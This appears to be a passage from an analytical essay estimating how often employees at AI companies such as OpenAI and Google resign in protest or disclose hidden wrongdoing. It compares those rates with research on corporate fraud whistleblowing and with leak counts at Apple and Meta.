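Much of the misconduct was also fairly minor, such as breaking rules about internet use. Corruption is a better comparison for the wrongdoing people fear at AI companies. In 2011 about 9% of employees saw bribery, kickbacks or something similar, and roughly half of them reported it. If 18% of those who reported it went outside the company, that is about 8 in every 1,000 employees. The true figure may be higher, since employees say they are more willing to go outside about serious crimes.

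### How often employees expose serious fraud

Surveys measure how many people report misconduct, but not how often their reports bring it to light. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with over $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed the weak ones, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who had exposed it.

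Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. The employee share was 19% in the 2007 version of the paper, so revisions to the method made little difference.

Dyck and colleagues credited whoever started the chain of events that exposed a fraud. They credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. By the same rule, the anonymous source exposed Google's Dragonfly project, and Jack Poulson only added to what was known. The 17% may be too low, because an employee could have secretly tipped off the journalist or regulator who got the credit.

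All 216 frauds in the study came to light, so it misses undetected frauds, just as the record of AI secrets misses those that were kept. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the amount of undetected fraud using the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, after the Enron scandal. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, while reporters and investors searched those companies for similar fraud. These clients made up about a fifth of large public companies, and earlier research suggested that they were no more dishonest than the rest.

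Dyck and colleagues compared former Andersen clients with other companies to see how often frauds that began before the scandal came to light. If frauds surface three times as often under intense scrutiny, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of them. The study's best estimate of the share caught was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. This implies that about 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year.

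Taken together, the two studies suggest that about a third of serious corporate frauds come to light and that employees expose 17% of those, or about 6% of all serious frauds. The share rises to about 8% using Dyck and colleagues' higher detection rate of 47%, which is for securities fraud in general. Both estimates are low, given that many frauds must have been visible to several people.

In contrast, insiders exposed all four of the long-kept secrets at Google and OpenAI described earlier. Auditors, regulators, analysts and investors all look for false accounts, but none of them had the job of looking for a censored search engine or a harsh exit agreement. When nobody else is looking, almost all exposures will come from employees, even if they rarely speak out, so this difference does not show that AI staff are more willing to speak out than other corporate staff.

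Money also affects who speaks up. In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The American government is the victim of many healthcare frauds, and a person who reports one can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. California's SB 53 protects some AI staff from retaliation but offers them no comparable reward.

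### What happens to ordinary whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied 30 famous cases, which can't be used to estimate a base rate but are useful for comparing costs. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news reports, and gave ranges where the evidence was incomplete.

Employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases and unjustly fired 20% to 30% of the whistleblowers. Speaking out harmed the careers of roughly half and helped the careers of 17% to 30%. At least four whistleblowers received death threats.

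Ordinary employees who report misconduct face retaliation less often. In the 2013 American survey, 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation. The figure for 2023 was 49%, but the survey's questions about retaliation had changed. By contrast, 82% of the named employees in Dyck and colleagues' fraud cases said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or been given very different duties.

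Retaliation is probably more likely when a disclosure is more public, though cases with an obvious victim are also more newsworthy. The six named technology whistleblowers in AIWI's collection had similarly mixed outcomes, so AI staff who speak out under their own names don't seem to face unusually small risks.

### Counting critics and disclosures at OpenAI and Google

No one publishes leak rates for AI companies, but the known cases allow a rough count. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and about 4,500 in March 2026. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it had about 1,200 employees in mid-2024 and 3,000 in September 2025. Google had 80,000 to 88,000 in 2018.

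The low counts of critical resignations include only people who left and criticised their employer under their own names. At OpenAI in 2024 these were Kokotajlo, Leike, Balaji and Brundage. The high count adds Adler, who warned about the whole industry, and the six other former employees who signed the Right to Warn letter. Some of those six may have left before 2024. Google's high count for 2018 includes the dozen people who reportedly resigned over Maven and about five who resigned over Dragonfly.

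The low counts for disclosures include the fewest people who could have supplied the main revelations. For OpenAI in 2024, these are one source for the exit agreements, two for the security breach and one for the complaint to the SEC. OpenAI's high count adds Kokotajlo, for his staffing figures, and Aschenbrenner, for the document he shared. Google's high count adds the sources for follow-up stories about Maven and Dragonfly.

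The second OpenAI row covers the same 12 months as AIWI's collection of anonymous cases. The row's low count includes only people AIWI clearly identifies as insiders and whose number can be estimated. The high count includes 18 sources who might have worked for OpenAI, although some were probably outside testers or business partners.

| Company and period | Staff | Critical resignations | Per 1,000 staff | People who disclosed hidden facts | Per 1,000 staff |
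|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 1,200 | 4–11 | 3.3–9.2 | 4–6 | 3.3–5.0 |
| OpenAI, March 2025 to February 2026 | 3,000 | 1–3 | 0.3–1.0 | 2–18 | 0.7–6.0 |
| Google, 2018 | 85,000 | 1–17 | 0.01–0.20 | 4–16 | 0.05–0.19 |
| Google, 2026 | 200,000 | 3–6 | 0.02–0.03 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind alone, 2026 | 10,200 | 3–5 | 0.3–0.5 | Unknown | Unknown |

All these figures are uncertain. The same person may have spoken to several reporters, and a single article may have relied on unmentioned sources. Some critics and sources had already left, so the group they came from includes former staff and is larger than the current staff. The counts also omit routine business leaks, such as product launch dates.

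The disclosure rates in the table are all well below the 30 to 60 per 1,000 ordinary employees who disclose something outside their company each year. This gap doesn't show that AI staff are unusually discreet, because the survey asked people confidentially about anything they had told anyone outside, while the table counts only disclosures that became public. An OpenAI employee who privately complained to a regulator about unpaid overtime would appear in the survey figure but not in the table.

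The estimate for corruption, about 8 per 1,000, is a fairer comparison. OpenAI's rate in 2024, 3.3 to 5.0, is not far below it, even though most private reports by OpenAI's staff are missing from the count. This might mean OpenAI's staff disclosed more than ordinary employees would have, but 2024 was exceptionally turbulent at the company, while the survey figure covers ordinary years at ordinary firms.

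### Leaks at Apple and Meta

Apple and Meta, Facebook's parent company, are closer matches for Google because they are also large, rich and famous technology companies. In a 2018 memo that someone leaked to Bloomberg, Apple told employees that it had caught 29 people leaking information the year before and that 12 of them had been arrested, according to Engadget's *Leaked Apple memo reveals 12 people were arrested for leaking last year* (2018). The 29 included employees, contractors and people at suppliers.

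Apple employed between 100,000 and 150,000 people at the time, so 29 leakers would be 0.19 to 0.29 per 1,000. The rate for employees alone must be lower. Meta announced in February 2025 that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for leaking, a similar rate of 0.25 to 0.29 per 1,000 if it employed 70,000 to 80,000 people. Meta is also a frontier AI company, but it did not say how many of the 20 worked on AI.

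Google's leak rate in 2018 was 0.05 to 0.19 per 1,000 staff, no higher than Apple's or Meta's. OpenAI's rate in 2024 was more than ten times higher, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because Apple and Meta counted people they had caught, while OpenAI's count includes sources it may never have identified. If Apple caught only one leaker in ten, its real rate would have been 2 to 3 per 1,000, close to OpenAI's.

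The leaks also had different purposes. One leak that Apple complained about revealed what its head of software engineering had said about the company's plans at an internal meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). An employee who leaks such information is willing to break a confidentiality rule, perhaps for attention or as a favour to a reporter, but may not be willing to expose a crime. By contrast, the people who leaked details of Google's Dragonfly project and OpenAI's exit agreements revealed practices that many of their colleagues thought were wrong.

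### Why AI staff might really be more willing to speak

AI companies have recruited many people who care about the effects of AI, sometimes more than about the company. This may make these employees quicker to object. In the 2011 American survey, 72% of employees who shared their company's values reported the misconduct they saw, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Beri and Baker found moral motives in at least 87% of their cases. But belief in a company's mission can also make people protect the company.

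Wealth should also make staff more willing to report misconduct. Among employees whose finances had improved over two years, 78% reported misconduct, compared with 57% of those whose finances had got worse. Richer employees were also more willing to go to the government. But well-paid people have more to lose, and Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers may need larger rewards than those in finance because their careers are so lucrative.

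Researchers who can easily find another job have less reason to fear dismissal, but also less reason to fix problems at their current employer. In the survey, 70% of employees who planned to stay at least three years reported misconduct, compared with 57% of those who planned to leave within two. A researcher with several job offers may leave and criticise the company afterwards. This fits the AI record well, since there have been many critical resignations and few disclosures of secrets.

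Support from other people seems to matter more than any of these. Only 38% of employees with weak support at work reported misconduct, compared with about 80% of those with strong support. AI safety staff often know researchers at other companies and at non-profits, and groups such as AIWI now advise people who are thinking of speaking out. The same network can also discourage disclosure. Beri and Baker point out that the AI industry is tight-knit, so a whistleblower may lose friends as well as a job. Such social consequences discouraged about half or more of the people they studied.

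Google and OpenAI also hired people who were used to arguing with their managers. Employees who felt they had influence reported misconduct 76% of the time, compared with 52% for those who felt they had none. Internal debate made the Maven campaign possible. But employees who get a fair hearing inside the company have less need to leak. Where employees trusted senior managers, 14% of those who reported misconduct reported it outside the company, compared with 30% where they didn't. If OpenAI's staff leaked unusually often in 2024, distrust after Sam Altman's dismissal and return may explain more of it than any habit of debate.

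These survey results are all correlations in self-reported data. A confident person, for example, may both feel influential and report more misconduct. The results still make it plausible that AI staff are somewhat more willing to speak up than ordinary employees, especially openly.

### Why the difference might be only apparent

Reporters pay far more attention to OpenAI than to an insurance company of the same size. Newspapers around the world may report an OpenAI researcher's resignation and warning, while an insurance analyst who posts a similar complaint on LinkedIn will probably reach only friends and former colleagues. Dyck and colleagues found a related pattern in fraud cases. The media's share of exposures rose from 13% to 24% when they gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, apparently because reporters focused on the biggest stories.

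Small companies with famous products will also seem to leak more per employee, even if their staff are no more willing to talk. By the low count, four people disclosed hidden facts at each of OpenAI in 2024 and Google in 2018, but Google had about 70 times as many employees. A newspaper will publish only a limited number of stories about one company, and one source is enough to reveal a secret. So the number of known disclosures may not rise much as a company grows, which would lower the rate per employee.

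Some apparent leaks, including several in AIWI's collection, were public disputes or came from outsiders. Counting them all as leaks by AI staff would make those staff look much less discreet than they are. The high count for OpenAI in the year AIWI covers is nine times the low count, mostly because the published descriptions don't show who employed the sources.

The result also depends on which years are counted. OpenAI's critical resignations fell from at least 3.3 per 1,000 staff in 2024, a crisis year, to between 0.3 and 1.0 in the later period. Using 2024 alone would overstate the company's normal rate.

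AI secrets don't clearly come out faster than other secrets, either. Where Beri and Baker could date ongoing wrongdoing, it typically lasted about three years. The four shared secrets at Google and OpenAI lasted between six months and five years. The comparison is loose because Beri and Baker measured how long the wrongdoing continued, not how long it stayed secret, and because all four AI secrets eventually came out.

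### Who dissents more, and who discloses more?

AI staff very probably (about 90% confidence) dissent in public more often than ordinary corporate staff. Press attention can explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. Even at DeepMind's lower rate of 0.3 critical resignations per 1,000 staff a year, a company with 150,000 employees would have about 45 named people resign and publicly criticise it every year. It is hard to think of a large bank or retailer with anything like that number, even allowing for the many complaints that reporters ignore.

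A comparison within Google supports the same conclusion. DeepMind has about 5% of the staff of Google's parent company, yet five of the six people in the 2026 count came from it. They worked under the same top executives as the rest of Google's staff, so general anger at the company can't easily explain the concentration. Many DeepMind researchers work on the technology whose dangers worry them, and they can find other jobs. A resigning DeepMind researcher is also more newsworthy than a resigning salesperson, but newsworthiness would have to account for a more than tenfold difference.

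The evidence on disclosure is too weak for a firm answer. There is perhaps a 60% chance that AI staff disclose hidden wrongdoing more often than ordinary employees in a similar position, and a very large difference seems unlikely. OpenAI's high rate in 2024 and the survey evidence on wealth and support suggest that AI staff disclose more. But Google's rate was no higher than the rate at which Apple caught leakers, and most departing safety staff have been reluctant to reveal anything confidential.

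We would have better evidence if someone confidentially asked AI staff and ordinary technology workers the same questions about what they had seen, whether they had reported it and whom they had told. Employees appear to expose 6% to 8% of serious frauds. Until someone does such a survey, that figure is a more cautious guide to what AI staff would do about hidden wrongdoing than the number who have resigned in protest.
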